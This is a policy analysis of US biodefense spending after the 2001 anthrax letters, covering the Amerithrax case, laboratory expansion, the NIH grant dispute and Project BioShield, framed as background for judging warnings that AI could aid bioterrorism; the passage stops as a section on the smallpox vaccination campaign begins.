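# The US biodefense spending surge after 2001 and what it implies for warnings about AI and bioterrorism

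## The anthrax letters and the ideas needed to judge the response

Biodefense means measures to prevent, detect or limit harm from a deliberate biological attack; many of them also help against natural disease. It was a small field in the United States until autumn 2001, when someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators, and five people died. The federal government then spent tens of billions of dollars on vaccines, drugs, laboratories and air sensors. No comparable attack on the country followed, and critics came to believe that officials had exaggerated the threat. AI companies and some scientists now warn that AI systems could help people make biological weapons. Many specialists who worked in biosecurity through the 2000s are wary of these warnings because they think they have heard similar ones before.

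### The worries of the 1990s

The US government had been worried about biological weapons for a decade when the letters arrived. In his foreword to *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), a monograph by the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg, Douglas Lovelace, director of the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, traced the worry to four developments. From about 1990, US officials repeatedly suggested that more states, and even terrorist groups, were seeking biological weapons. Between 1989 and 1992 it emerged that the Soviet Union had secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons and which it had ratified in 1975. In 1995 United Nations inspectors confirmed that Iraq had run a covert programme since 1974 and had stockpiled agents between 1988 and 1991.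 Also in 1995, after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, investigators learned that the cult had spent four years trying and failing to produce and disperse two biological agents.

These discoveries were strong evidence that governments could make these weapons, but at the start of 2001 there was little evidence that a terrorist group could. The Soviet Union and Iraq had the money, staff and secrecy of a state, while the one terrorist group on Lovelace's list had failed.

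### The letters

The bacterium *Bacillus anthracis* causes anthrax. It forms hardy spores that can infect the skin (cutaneous anthrax, usually treatable) or the lungs (inhalational anthrax, far more deadly). The disease does not usually spread from person to person, so the harm is largely limited to people exposed to the spores.

Two letters postmarked 18 September 2001, a week after the attacks on New York and Washington, went to the NBC news anchor Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. Two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. All four were postmarked Trenton, New Jersey. Investigators inferred from the pattern of illness that other letters had gone to ABC, CBS and American Media, a publisher in Boca Raton, Florida, but they never found them. Each recovered letter was dated 09-11-01 and ended with "Allah is great", according to the US Department of Justice's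 *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), the official account of the case.

On 4 October health officials announced that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at American Media, had inhalational anthrax, the first such case in the country since 1976. He died the next day. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* (Jernigan, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2002) later showed that nine people, including Stevens, had already fallen ill by the time he died. Doctors had not recognised anthrax in any of the other eight.

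An aide opened the letter to Daschle on 15 October. Health officials took nasal swabs from 625 people who might have breathed the spores, and 28 tested positive. The exposed staff quickly received antibiotics, and none became ill. Investigators had not expected sealed letters to infect the postal workers who sorted them, and guidance at the time recommended antibiotics only for people directly exposed to an envelope containing spores. The Brentwood mail centre in Washington, which had handled both Senate letters, stayed open until 21 October. Thomas Morris, who worked there, died that day, and his colleague Joseph Curseen died the next.

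Jernigan and colleagues counted 22 cases, 11 inhalational and 11 cutaneous, and five deaths, all from the inhalational form. Twenty of the 22 people had handled mail or spent time at places that processed or received contaminated mail. Investigators could not find how the last two people to die, Kathy Nguyen, who worked in a hospital stockroom in Manhattan, and Ottilie Lundgren, a 94-year-old living in Connecticut, were exposed. The most likely source was letters that had picked up spores from other letters. Infection by this route seems to have been very rare. The contaminated centres in New Jersey and Washington processed 85 million pieces of mail after the October letters, and heightened hospital surveillance covering 10.5 million people nearby found no further cases.

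The attacks caused far more disruption than the number of people who fell ill would suggest. Spores contaminated 35 postal facilities and commercial mailrooms. Brentwood did not reopen until December 2003, and the New Jersey centre not until March 2005.

Accounts of the episode put the number of people who received antibiotics anywhere from about 10,000 to more than 30,000 because they count different groups. Jernigan and colleagues reported that about 32,000 people started taking the drugs, but health officials advised only about 10,300 of them to finish the 60-day course. Most of the rest had begun as a precaution. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention explained in *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, 2001* (2001) that local authorities in some areas helped people get pills if they had handled mail in a building where spores were found, even when their own exposure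 did not warrant treatment, and that these people could stop early. Leonard Cole, a writer on bioterrorism, blurred the two groups in a ten-year review for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point by describing at least 30,000 people as "deemed at risk"; the Justice Department applied the same phrase to 10,000. For *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* (2002), Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues interviewed 6,178 of the people advised to finish the course, and only 44% said they had.

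### The search for the sender

Foreign terrorists were the first suspects. On 15 October a reporter asked President George W. Bush whether the anthrax was connected to Osama bin Laden, and he answered that there "may be some possible link" but no hard evidence yet (Public Papers of the Presidents, *Remarks Following Discussions With Prime Minister Silvio Berlusconi of Italy*, 2001). Five days later he said in a radio address that investigators had no evidence tying the anthrax to the network behind the September attacks (Dawn, *Anthrax not linked to Osama*, 2001). The suspicion persisted. Mauroni (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax*, recalls from his time as a Pentagon analyst that many people suspected al-Qaida mainly because it had struck a month earlier, and that the Army sent detection vehicles to monitor the air around the building. Others wondered about Russia or Iraq. The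 Los Angeles Times, in *Answers in Anthrax Probe Only Yield More Questions*, noted that Iraqi involvement could open a new front in the war on terrorism.

For years investigators did not know whether a state, a foreign group, a domestic group or one person had sent the letters. They looked at more than 1,000 suspects. In August 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft publicly named Steven Hatfill, a former Army biodefense researcher, as a "person of interest". Hatfill was not involved, and in 2008 the government cleared him and paid him $5.82 million to settle his lawsuit.

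By then the inquiry had moved to another scientist, Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for decades at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which too many laboratories held for the strain alone to identify the sender. But cultures grown from the letters included a few mutant variants, and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) paid for genetic tests that could detect four of the mutations. It ran these on more than 1,000 samples from 20 laboratories, and in 2007 it concluded that the spores descended from a single flask at Fort Detrick, labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and kept. The US Department of Justice added circumstantial evidence, including the hours he spent in his laboratory just before each mailing, and suggested that he acted because his life's work looked likely to fail unless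 something unexpected happened. Ivins died on 29 July 2008 after an overdose, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. In February 2010 the department closed the case with the finding, never tested in court, that he alone had mailed the letters.

The FBI had meanwhile asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the science. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) confirmed that the investigators had identified the strain correctly and that nobody had genetically engineered it. The genetic results were consistent with descent from the flask RMR-1029 but did not prove it, and the link was "not as conclusive as stated" by the Justice Department. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another laboratory's cultures, a possibility the FBI had not rigorously explored. Late in its work, the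 committee also learned of samples from an undisclosed overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests of the samples for Ames strain DNA gave inconsistent results and no live anthrax grew, and the committee asked for a fuller review. It concluded that the science alone could not settle where the spores in the letters came from.

Later reviews did not close the main gap in the evidence. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), in *Anthrax* (2014), found the genetic tests generally valid, though the FBI had lacked a common framework for developing them. In 2007, an FBI team recommended experiments to learn whether the mutations were unique to Ivins's flask, but the FBI never did them, PBS reported in *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*.

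None of this clears Ivins. The committee took no view on anyone's guilt and did not examine the evidence from ordinary police work, on which much of the case rests. The government has named a culprit and has a plausible case against him, but the scientific link is weaker than it first claimed.

### What the letters were evidence of

The sender's identity affects what the letters show about the threat from terrorists. If al-Qaida had made the spores, the letters would have shown that a group bent on mass murder had acquired a working biological weapon. If Ivins made them, they showed that an expert employed by the US government, with years of practice and a supply of the bacteria, could make one. That is alarming too, but it is little evidence of what terrorists can do. Writing in 2005, before investigators had named a culprit, Leitenberg held that nobody could judge what the letters implied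 about terrorist groups until investigators had found the sender and ruled out a link to the US biodefense programme.

In *Biological Threats* (2010), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said that people had taken the letters as confirmation of catastrophic scenarios, even though the anthrax seemed to come from a US laboratory whose capabilities no terrorist could approach. The first point is fair, but the second goes further than the evidence, because the National Research Council found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill or time the sender had needed. That finding doesn't support the claim that only a state laboratory could have produced the material, or the claim that an amateur could have.

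Congress appropriated almost $30 billion within four years, without waiting for an answer. Lovelace wrote that this had happened "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis".

### Threat, vulnerability and three other terms

Lovelace's complaint depends on a distinction between vulnerability and threat that people ignore in everyday speech. A *vulnerability* is what an attack could do if someone carried it out well, whether or not anyone can or wants to. A postal system that runs everyone's letters through the same machines is vulnerable to contaminated mail even if nobody sends any. A *threat* is an actor with the intent and capability to exploit a vulnerability. A microbiologist who has a stock of anthrax and wants to frighten the country is a threat, but a cult that wants the same thing and has only harmless bacteria is not yet one.

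Smallpox shows how much vulnerability and threat can differ. The United States stopped routine vaccination in the early 1970s, leaving most Americans unprotected against a contagious disease that used to kill about three in ten of the people it infected. But the virus no longer circulates in nature, and only two laboratories in the world officially hold it. Leitenberg examined US government exercises that imagined terrorists releasing smallpox or plague, and judged that producing either in a form fit for such an attack was far beyond the ability of any known international terrorist group, then or in the near future. Such an exercise can accurately show how badly hospitals would cope without showing whether the attack will happen.

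Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year if the annual chance of an attack is 1 in 100, but only one death a year if the chance is 1 in 100,000. The vulnerability is the same in both cases, so officials who study only the vulnerability cannot tell which one they face.

Much of what the United States bought after 2001 reduces vulnerability to an attack. A *medical countermeasure* is a vaccine, drug or antitoxin held for use against a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack, such as the antibiotics that postal workers received from the national stockpile in October 2001. Countermeasures make an attack less deadly, but they do not make anyone less able or less willing to attempt one.

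The debate about AI largely concerns the capability half of a threat. Capability depends partly on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people gain by doing and by working with others, and that written instructions do not fully convey. A trainee surgeon who has read every textbook still cannot operate safely until she has practised beside someone who can. If a lack of this skill stops most would-be attackers, better access to information helps them only a little. Researchers test this by measuring *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with other resources, such as the internet alone. If 30 of 100 beginners complete a laboratory exercise using web searches, and 40 of another 100 complete it using web searches and an AI system, the uplift is ten percentage points.

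The dispute raises two questions. The first is whether, after 2001, officials and experts inflated the threat, meaning that they presented it as more likely, nearer or graver than the evidence available at the time supported. Later evidence is excluded because nobody had traced the spores to Fort Detrick when Congress approved the first funding, and it would be unfair to judge the decisions of 2002 by a finding of 2007. The second question is whether the answer to the first tells us anything about current warnings about AI.

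## How much was spent, on what, and with what side effects

The apparent size of the surge depends on the starting year and which agencies are counted. Fiscal 2001 ended on 30 September, four days before officials announced the first anthrax case. For that year, a White House chart, *HHS Biodefense Funding*, shows $294 million for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) alone. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* gives $1.33 billion across 11 departments and agencies. That total includes $734 million for the Defense Department, some of it for soldiers' protective equipment. The remaining $0.6 billion or so includes $175 million for the Postal Service, presumably to deal with the anthrax letters, even though the fiscal year had already ended.

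HHS spending rose tenfold in a single year, to $2.9 billion in fiscal 2002, and settled at about $4 billion a year. On the centre's broader count, spending rose about fivefold, to roughly $6.5 billion a year from fiscal 2004, excluding Project BioShield and a one-off payment to the Postal Service. The growth is smaller on this count because it includes the armed forces, which already had a large programme in 2001.

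The most detailed count, in Tara Kirk Sell and Matthew Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), puts federal funding for civilian biodefense at $78.8 billion from fiscal 2001 to 2014. The last $6.7 billion was still only a budget request at the time. The count excludes programmes that serve only troops, money for pandemic influenza alone, and general disaster programmes that do not mention biodefense. For fiscal 2001 to 2005 it totals $24.4 billion, while the Center for Arms Control's figures add up to $28.6 billion. Almost all of the difference comes from whether military and postal spending is included.

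### Money with one purpose and money with several

Sell and Watson also sorted the programmes by purpose. They classed a programme as solely biodefense if it focused entirely on deliberate biological threats to civilians, as with BioWatch and its air samplers. They classed it as having several purposes if at least one major element was specifically about biodefense but it also served other goals, such as treating hurricane victims or understanding natural infections. The second group includes all the biodefense research that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded through its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). The table shows some of the largest items.

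| Programme | Fiscal 2001–2014 | Class given by Sell and Watson |
|---|---|---|
| NIAID biodefense research | $17.2 billion | Several purposes |
| Preparedness funding for state and local health departments | $10.3 billion | Several purposes |
| Strategic National Stockpile of medicines | $7.0 billion | Several purposes |
| Hospital preparedness grants | $5.2 billion | Several purposes |
| Project BioShield | $5.8 billion | Solely biodefense |
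| Homeland Security research on biological countermeasures | $2.0 billion | Solely biodefense |
| Defense Department work on biological threats abroad | $1.9 billion | Solely biodefense |
| BioWatch, from fiscal 2007 | $0.7 billion | Solely biodefense |

By this method, only $13.9 billion, about 18% of the total, went to programmes with no purpose other than biodefense. The share was 26% in fiscal 2001 to 2005 and roughly 8% to 12% in every later year except 2009. BioShield causes most of that variation because Congress funded it in a few very large instalments. It makes up $5.8 billion of the $13.9 billion, and without it the solely biodefense share is 14% for the first five years and 11% for the whole period. Even BioShield was not purely biodefense, since it also bought drugs against radiation, and officials moved $137 million of its money to pandemic influenza.

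Sell and Watson had an interest in finding that biodefense money did good more widely, because they worked at a centre devoted to biodefense. They were senior analysts at the UPMC Center for Health Security in Baltimore, which was called the Center for Biosecurity until 2013. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg accuses several people of exaggerating the danger, including Tara O'Toole, who directed the centre in the mid-2000s. But Sell and Watson published their figures line by line, so a sceptic can sort the programmes differently and see what changes.

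Critics have also chosen comparisons that suit their case. Leitenberg compares $64 billion of spending with the five Americans bioterrorism has killed. This attributes the full cost of hospital grants and infectious disease research to bioterrorism, although both have other uses.

### Wider uses or new labels

The 82% of spending that served several purposes may have prepared the country for bioterrorism while also improving its hospitals and laboratories. Or agencies may have labeled ordinary health work as biodefense because Congress was paying for biodefense, in which case the effort against bioterrorism was smaller than the totals suggest.

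Some of the wider benefits were real. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories in England, the United States and Germany, describes a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill of January 2002 that set aside $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Many of the roughly 2,000 US public health laboratories bought equipment, hired staff and began to offer round-the-clock service. But the history calls this surge brief, and the programmes with the most obvious everyday value later shrank most. In the fiscal 2014 budget request, funding for state and local preparedness was 30% below its 2002 level and funding for hospital preparedness was 46% below its 2006 level, while funding for NIAID's biodefense research was only about 17% below its 2006 level.

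The classification also makes the spending look more broadly useful than it was. Sell and Watson count a programme as having several purposes if it has any substantial goal beyond biodefense, however the money divides between its goals. The Center for Arms Control noted that the national stockpile mainly holds countermeasures to biological agents, yet Sell and Watson put all $7 billion of it in that group. Counting the stockpile and NIAID's research as solely biodefense would raise that category's share from 18% to 48%. That is too high, because NIAID's biodefense money also paid for work on influenza, tuberculosis and food poisoning. The true share must lie between the two figures, and the published budgets do not allow a closer estimate.

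There is also some evidence of relabelling, part of it from NIAID itself. The institute's question-and-answer document, *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005), explained that NIAID's general microbiology budget had paid for research on anthrax and plague before 2003. Biodefense money then paid for many of those projects, which freed general funds for research on other microbes. Labels also became looser over time. Sell and Watson found that agencies had merged some biodefense programmes with other budget lines, which made the totals look higher. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, used a broader heading that included natural epidemics, major disasters and accidental releases.

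Most of the growth was new money, however, even where it funded familiar work. Relabelling existing work would have raised agencies' biodefense budgets but not their overall budgets. NIAID's overall budget rose from $2.0 billion in fiscal 2001 to $4.1 billion in 2004, and biodefense accounted for about three quarters of the increase. Federal money for state and local preparedness rose from $67 million to $940 million in one year.

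Because biodefense spending had wider uses, less of it was wasted if officials overestimated the threat of bioterrorism. But those uses don't show that officials judged the threat correctly, since a hospital grant is just as useful in a hurricane whatever terrorists can do.

Very little of the money went to stopping anyone from acquiring a weapon. The Center for Arms Control put spending on prevention at $874 million for fiscal 2001 to 2008, less than 2% of the $48.3 billion it counted in total. Most of the prevention money went to programmes in the former Soviet Union to secure pathogens and find other work for weapons scientists, and the rest went to export controls and the regulation of dangerous microbes. Research received about $20 billion.

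### The microbiologists' letter

NIAID's biodefense budget grew faster than almost anything else in the surge. It was $42 million in fiscal 2001, $187 million in 2002 and $1.6 billion by 2004. (Leonard Cole's review for the Combating Terrorism Center starts from $200 million in 2001, which looks like the following year's figure.)

In early 2005, 758 microbiologists who had received NIH grants in bacteriology and mycology, or had served on the committees that awarded them, objected to the agency's shift in funding towards biodefense. *Science* published their letter to the NIH director as Altman, Bassler and colleagues (2005), *An Open Letter to Elias Zerhouni*. One of its organisers, Richard Ebright of Rutgers University, had compared NIH's records of grant approvals before and after the change in policy. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns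 About Shift in Funds*, the signatories said that funding for research on bacteria that are rare or absent in the United States, such as anthrax, had risen fifteenfold since 2001, while grants for basic research on bacteria that cause diseases such as tuberculosis and syphilis had fallen by 27% to 41%. Within a month, 77 of NIH's own scientists also criticised its priorities, though Miller noted in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that they avoided blaming biodefense in their letter.

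NIAID replied that nobody had diverted any money. The administration had decided to spend about $1.5 billion a year on biodefense research, and if NIH had not received those funds, the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security would have. NIAID's non-biodefense budget had grown by more than 50% between fiscal 2000 and 2005, about as fast as the rest of NIH's budget.

The institute also criticized Ebright's figures. He had counted only grants that passed through four review panels, when between 21 and 30 panels were reviewing NIAID's grants in the field. This is the more serious objection, because if grants had moved to other panels, his method would have recorded a fall that never happened. He had also compared a period of five years with one of four years and four months, but the shorter period would lower a count of grants by only about 13%.

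NIAID had the stronger argument about money, but its figures do not fully resolve the complaint about basic bacteriology. Its non-biodefense budget also covers HIV, asthma and much else, so it could grow while basic bacteriology shrank. NIAID did show that awards for research on bacterial physiology rose from 2003, but that total appears to include grants from the new biodefense money, and the signatories were complaining about exactly that shift towards biodefense. NIAID also conceded that the number of its grants outside biodefense had fallen from 3,478 in 2003 to an estimated 3,280 in 2005, which it blamed on rising costs and a flat budget. Cole cites an assessment that found the numbers too "convoluted" for a clear verdict.

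The dispute over grants reflected a disagreement about the threat. The signatories measured a microbe's importance by how much illness it was causing. *Has Biodefense Gone Overboard?* (Enserink and Kaiser, 2005) reported that plague, anthrax and tularaemia were all negligible by that measure. A *Washington Post* editorial criticised the signatories for missing the implications of what security officials believed about al-Qaida, according to *Balancing Public Health and Bioterrorism Defenses* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2005), which reprinted two scientists' letters in reply. The microbiologists were right if an attack was very unlikely, but if a large attack was likely, the number of people anthrax killed in an ordinary year was a poor guide to how much research it deserved. Grant counts could not establish how likely an attack was.

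### More laboratories and more people with access

A second criticism is that the spending created new dangers. Researchers study dangerous microbes in high-containment laboratories, which US guidelines divide into two levels. Biosafety level 3 is for microbes such as anthrax that can infect people through the air and may kill them. Level 4 is for the most dangerous microbes, such as Ebola, which had no vaccine or treatment at the time. NIAID argued that the anthrax letters had exposed a shortage of these laboratories, and Congress paid for more.

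GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007) found that the number of level 4 laboratories had risen from five before the attacks to 15, including some that were unfinished or still being planned. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) reported that the number of level 3 laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to handle select agents, the most closely regulated pathogens, had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. Part of the early rise may reflect laboratories that already existed, because full registration became compulsory only in November 2003. Institutions could also count either one room or a whole suite as a laboratory, and laboratories that did not handle select agents did not have to register. All 12 federal agencies that GAO asked said they did not know how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

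Counts of people with access are just as uncertain. Cole gives an estimate of about 700 before the attacks and more than 14,000 by 2008, which would be a twentyfold increase. But the law did not require individual approval in 2001, and the later figure includes maintenance, security and computer staff. CDC used the same counting method from 2004 to 2008, and the number of people it had approved rose 24% over that period, from 8,335 to 10,365.

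Oversight did not keep pace with the number of registered level 3 laboratories, which more than tripled. Over the same period, the budget of the CDC office that inspected them fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million, and its inspectors increased from 25 to 28. GAO found no national standards for training laboratory workers. It also found no government-wide assessment of how many laboratories the country needed, because each agency had decided for itself.

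In one accident in February 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a flu-like and occasionally severe illness, while cleaning equipment after an experiment. She was an experienced microbiologist but was neither authorised to work with *Brucella* nor trained to handle it. Federal inspectors visited 13 days later but had no way of knowing about the infection. Her doctor thought she had flu, and it took two months to identify the cause. The university then did not report the case, although the law required it to. The case came to light a year later only because a watchdog group was reading university documents about something else. *Brucella* rarely spreads between people, so nobody else was in much danger.

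More seriously, if the Justice Department was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attack that set off the expansion, the attack came from inside the biodefense programme, and the government responded by giving more people the same kind of access. GAO warned that the risk from insiders might grow with the number of experts. But it also noted that Ivins, assuming he was guilty, was one rogue insider in about 60 years, among several thousand scientists and technicians with similar opportunities.

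If everyone with access poses the same small risk, doubling their number would halve the expected wait for another such attack, from about 60 years to 30. But a rate based on one case is very uncertain, and the risk per person may have changed. Fort Detrick had no effective control over its stocks before the attacks, and a 2002 law introduced background checks and security plans for anyone working with select agents. Background checks may not identify the next attacker, though. The government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity found little evidence that staff screening programmes can predict who will become a threat. The Army certified Ivins under its own reliability programme in November 2007, the same month it barred him from its high-containment laboratories. Stock control was also slow to improve. In 2009 his former institute found 9,202 vials that were not listed in its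 catalogue, according to Leitenberg.

### Suspicion abroad

The surge may also have made other governments more suspicious. The Biological Weapons Convention allows countries to work with dangerous microbes for protective purposes, but much of that work uses the same knowledge, methods and materials as weapons research, so a government that sees a rival's biodefense programme growing quickly has to guess at its purpose. Leitenberg argued that some American research broke the spirit of the convention and perhaps its wording, and that inspectors who had found the same work in Iraq before 2002 would probably have treated it as proof of a weapons programme.

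He also expected the expansion to encourage other countries to start programmes, and noted that the number of national biodefense programmes had risen from 13 in 1993 to 25 in 2007. This is weak evidence that the United States was the cause. The count starts eight years before the surge, and other governments had their own reasons to worry after the discoveries about the Soviet Union and Iraq, and after the letters. The argument about suspicion does not depend on those numbers, but although it is plausible, it has little direct evidence behind it.

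### The defenders' answer

Defenders of the expansion did not deny that more laboratories mean more accidents. Cole called that point "unassailable" if safety at each laboratory stays the same, but argued that the benefits outweighed the danger. He pointed to a stockpile that could reach any American city within hours, a better understanding of how the immune system responds to infection, and stricter security than in 2001. He called the claim that the expansion had made the country less safe overall "overwrought". NIAID argued that developing vaccines and drugs against these microbes required safe places to study them, and that the new laboratories would also help against natural outbreaks.

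This is a reasonable case for having more laboratories than in 2001, but it does not show that the country needed as many as it built. GAO's main complaint was that nobody had tried to find out how many it needed. In 2009 GAO recommended that the government make one body responsible for deciding that number and weighing the risks of the whole network. In July 2014, after safety lapses at CDC laboratories, it reported that no federal body had that job, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. Without an assessment of needs and risks, neither Cole nor his opponents could measure whether the new laboratories had made the country safer.

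## Project BioShield: guaranteeing a market for medicines nobody else buys

The new laboratories could discover promising vaccines and drugs, but companies had to turn them into finished products, and few wanted to. Developing a vaccine can take 15 years and cost $500 million to $1.2 billion, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007). A company can recover that money from a flu vaccine because people buy it every winter. But hardly anyone buys a treatment for inhalational anthrax unless there is an attack, and then the government is almost the only customer. Companies might therefore not make the treatment even if the country were willing to pay for it.

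President Bush proposed Project BioShield in January 2003, and Congress enacted it in July 2004. Under the program, the government would promise to buy a medicine still in development, so that a company could invest knowing it would have a customer.

### How the guarantee works

The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*, a 2007 briefing for Congress, describes the procedure for approving a purchase. First, the Department of Homeland Security consults 30 to 40 experts and decides whether a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent poses a "material threat" to national security. It does not compare the agent's risk with that of other agents. HHS then assesses how an attack would affect public health and whether a suitable countermeasure already exists. If none exists, the two departments ask the president to approve a purchase. Presidents have delegated this decision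 to the White House budget director.

HHS can then sign a contract for a set number of doses at a set price, up to eight years before it expects delivery. Under the original law, the company received nothing until it delivered a substantial part of the order. If the company missed its deadline, HHS could cancel and pay nothing. The product did not need a licence from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but HHS needed enough evidence to expect one within eight years. The doses go into the national stockpile, and HHS has to replace them as they expire.

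Companies were unlikely to trust a promise that a later Congress could refuse to fund. Congress therefore set aside $5.593 billion in advance to cover ten years. After two small across-the-board cuts, $885 million became available in fiscal 2004, $2.508 billion in 2005 and $2.175 billion in 2009.

This arrangement removed the risk that nobody would buy a successful product, but the company still bore the risk that the product would fail. Suppose a vaccine costs $200 million to develop and has a 30% chance of working. To break even on average, the company must earn about $670 million if the vaccine works, and it has a 70% chance of losing the whole $200 million. A large company can spread such losses over many products, while a small one may go bankrupt.

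### The VaxGen contract

HHS gave its first BioShield contract to VaxGen, a small Californian biotechnology firm that had never had a vaccine licensed by the FDA. In November 2004 VaxGen agreed to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, enough to give 25 million people three doses each, for $877.5 million. The existing vaccine, BioThrax, required six doses over 18 months and then annual boosters. The Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had called BioThrax "far from optimal" in 2002.

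Until then NIAID had been developing the new vaccine cautiously. It paid two companies, VaxGen and the British firm Avecia, in case one failed, and it reimbursed their costs because nobody could predict them. When HHS signed the purchase contract, VaxGen was still at least a year from finishing its mid-stage human trials, yet the contract called for 25 million doses within two years. When GAO later asked how they had rated the chance of success, an HHS official said 80% to 90% and VaxGen said 10% to 15%. Industry experts told GAO that a vaccine at that stage typically has about a 30% chance of success and needs another five to eight years.

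VaxGen's officials said they had signed because they were counting on HHS to be flexible about the timetable. The gamble was also understandable financially, since a 10% to 15% chance of $877.5 million is worth roughly $90 million to $130 million before costs. Payment on delivery may have tended to attract the companies least able to deliver, because a small firm with few other prospects might take that bet when a large one with better uses for its scientists would not.

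HHS extended the deadline by two years in May 2006, but by then the task had become harder. In June 2005, seven months after the award, the FDA had published draft guidance on the evidence it would want before allowing an unlicensed product to be used in an emergency. NIAID had assumed a BioShield product needed to be about 30% of the way to a licence, but it took the guidance to mean 85% to 90%. HHS had also bought BioThrax as a stopgap, and the FDA told VaxGen that the new vaccine would be used only after the BioThrax ran out.

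VaxGen also could not show that its vaccine would stay stable in storage, which was a more basic problem. The company never had more than 120 staff, and its chief scientist left during the trials. On 3 November 2006 the FDA blocked the next trial over the stability data. VaxGen missed its deadline for starting that trial, and HHS cancelled the contract in December. Seven months earlier, GAO's Keith Rhodes had warned that the contract left little room for delay and put the financial burden solely on the company, according to Government Executive's *Continuing flaws in anthrax programs cited* (2006).

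The cancellation cost BioShield very little. VaxGen kept about $1.5 million for security upgrades that HHS had required, and the other $876 million or so became available for other purchases, though NIAID had paid separately for development. The delay was more serious, because five years after the letters the country still had no new anthrax vaccine. HHS described the delays as a normal part of drug development, while VaxGen blamed the government for changing its requirements. GAO found fault with both, but the decision to buy so early caused much of the failure. After the award, NIAID cancelled some of the later development work it had planned with VaxGen to free money for earlier tasks that the company was struggling to finish. HHS officials said they had felt an urgent need to act. GAO answered that by then three years had passed since the letters, long enough to temper urgency with realistic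 expectations.

### BARDA and the sharing of risk

Congress changed BioShield's design in the same week that HHS cancelled the contract. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), an HHS office that manages BioShield contracts and also pays companies for late-stage development. The act let HHS pay up to half of a BioShield contract's value before delivery, in instalments tied to agreed milestones. Both changes addressed what people in the field call the "valley of death", the expensive stretch between a promising laboratory result and a finished product, where small companies often run out of money.

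Milestone payments shift part of the loss from a failed vaccine from the company to taxpayers. If the company in the earlier example has received $150 million by the time its vaccine fails, it loses $50 million and taxpayers lose $150 million. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* (2011), critics objected that the government would inevitably pay for some unusable drugs, since most drugs fail in development, and that officials would be making choices industry could make better.

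Some of the projects failed, as a buyer who backs many uncertain products should expect. Kadlec (2013), in *Renewing the Project BioShield Act*, counted 80 candidate products that BARDA and its predecessor had supported since 2004, at a cost of $1.6 billion. He also counted 19 development contracts that had ended early because the company or the product fell short. Robert Kadlec had been President Bush's senior adviser on biodefense, and the biotechnology industry's trade association funded his paper, so his overall praise for BioShield deserves some skepticism. He conceded that the program had arguably not yet attracted many large pharmaceutical companies.

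Congress paid for BARDA's development work largely out of BioShield's fund. By the end of fiscal 2013, it had moved or cancelled $2.3 billion of the original $5.6 billion, including $1.8 billion that went to BARDA, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2014 briefing *The Project BioShield Act*. Companies complained that this undermined the guarantee, since the money had been set aside to protect it from later Congresses. But a lack of money had not limited purchases. HHS committed an average of $330 million a year, less than the $560 million Congress had planned for, apparently because too few products were ready to buy.

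The remaining $3.3 billion went on the products in this table. The last column lists uses they could have even if nobody ever attacks.

| Threat | What HHS bought | Cost | Possible use without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | The existing vaccine and two treatments | $1,454 million | Rare natural cases, laboratory workers |
| Smallpox | A safer vaccine and an antiviral drug | $1,085 million | Mpox, a related disease |
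| Botulinum toxin | An antitoxin | $476 million | Natural botulism |
| Radiation | Four drugs | $235 million | Nuclear accidents, some cancer care |
| Nerve agents | A drug to stop seizures | $58 million | Sedation in hospitals |

HHS spent about 90% of the money on countermeasures against anthrax, smallpox and botulinum toxin. It bought nothing through BioShield against eight other material threats, including plague and Ebola. That may have been sensible in some cases, since doctors can already treat plague with ordinary antibiotics.

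Keeping a stockpile also costs money every year. In 2007 GAO calculated that BioThrax worth $123 million would expire in 2008, and another $106 million worth in 2009. The armed forces were giving their troops the same vaccine and could have used the older doses first. HHS and the Defense Department had discussed this in 2004 but had not settled who would pay or cover the manufacturer's legal liability. HHS had also told the CDC to keep three expired batches for use in an emergency, although FDA rules prohibited using expired vaccine.

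### The smallpox vaccination campaign

BioShield's medicines stayed in storage until someone needed them, whereas in the 2003 smallpox vaccination campaign the government asked healthy people to accept a medical risk before any attack had happened.

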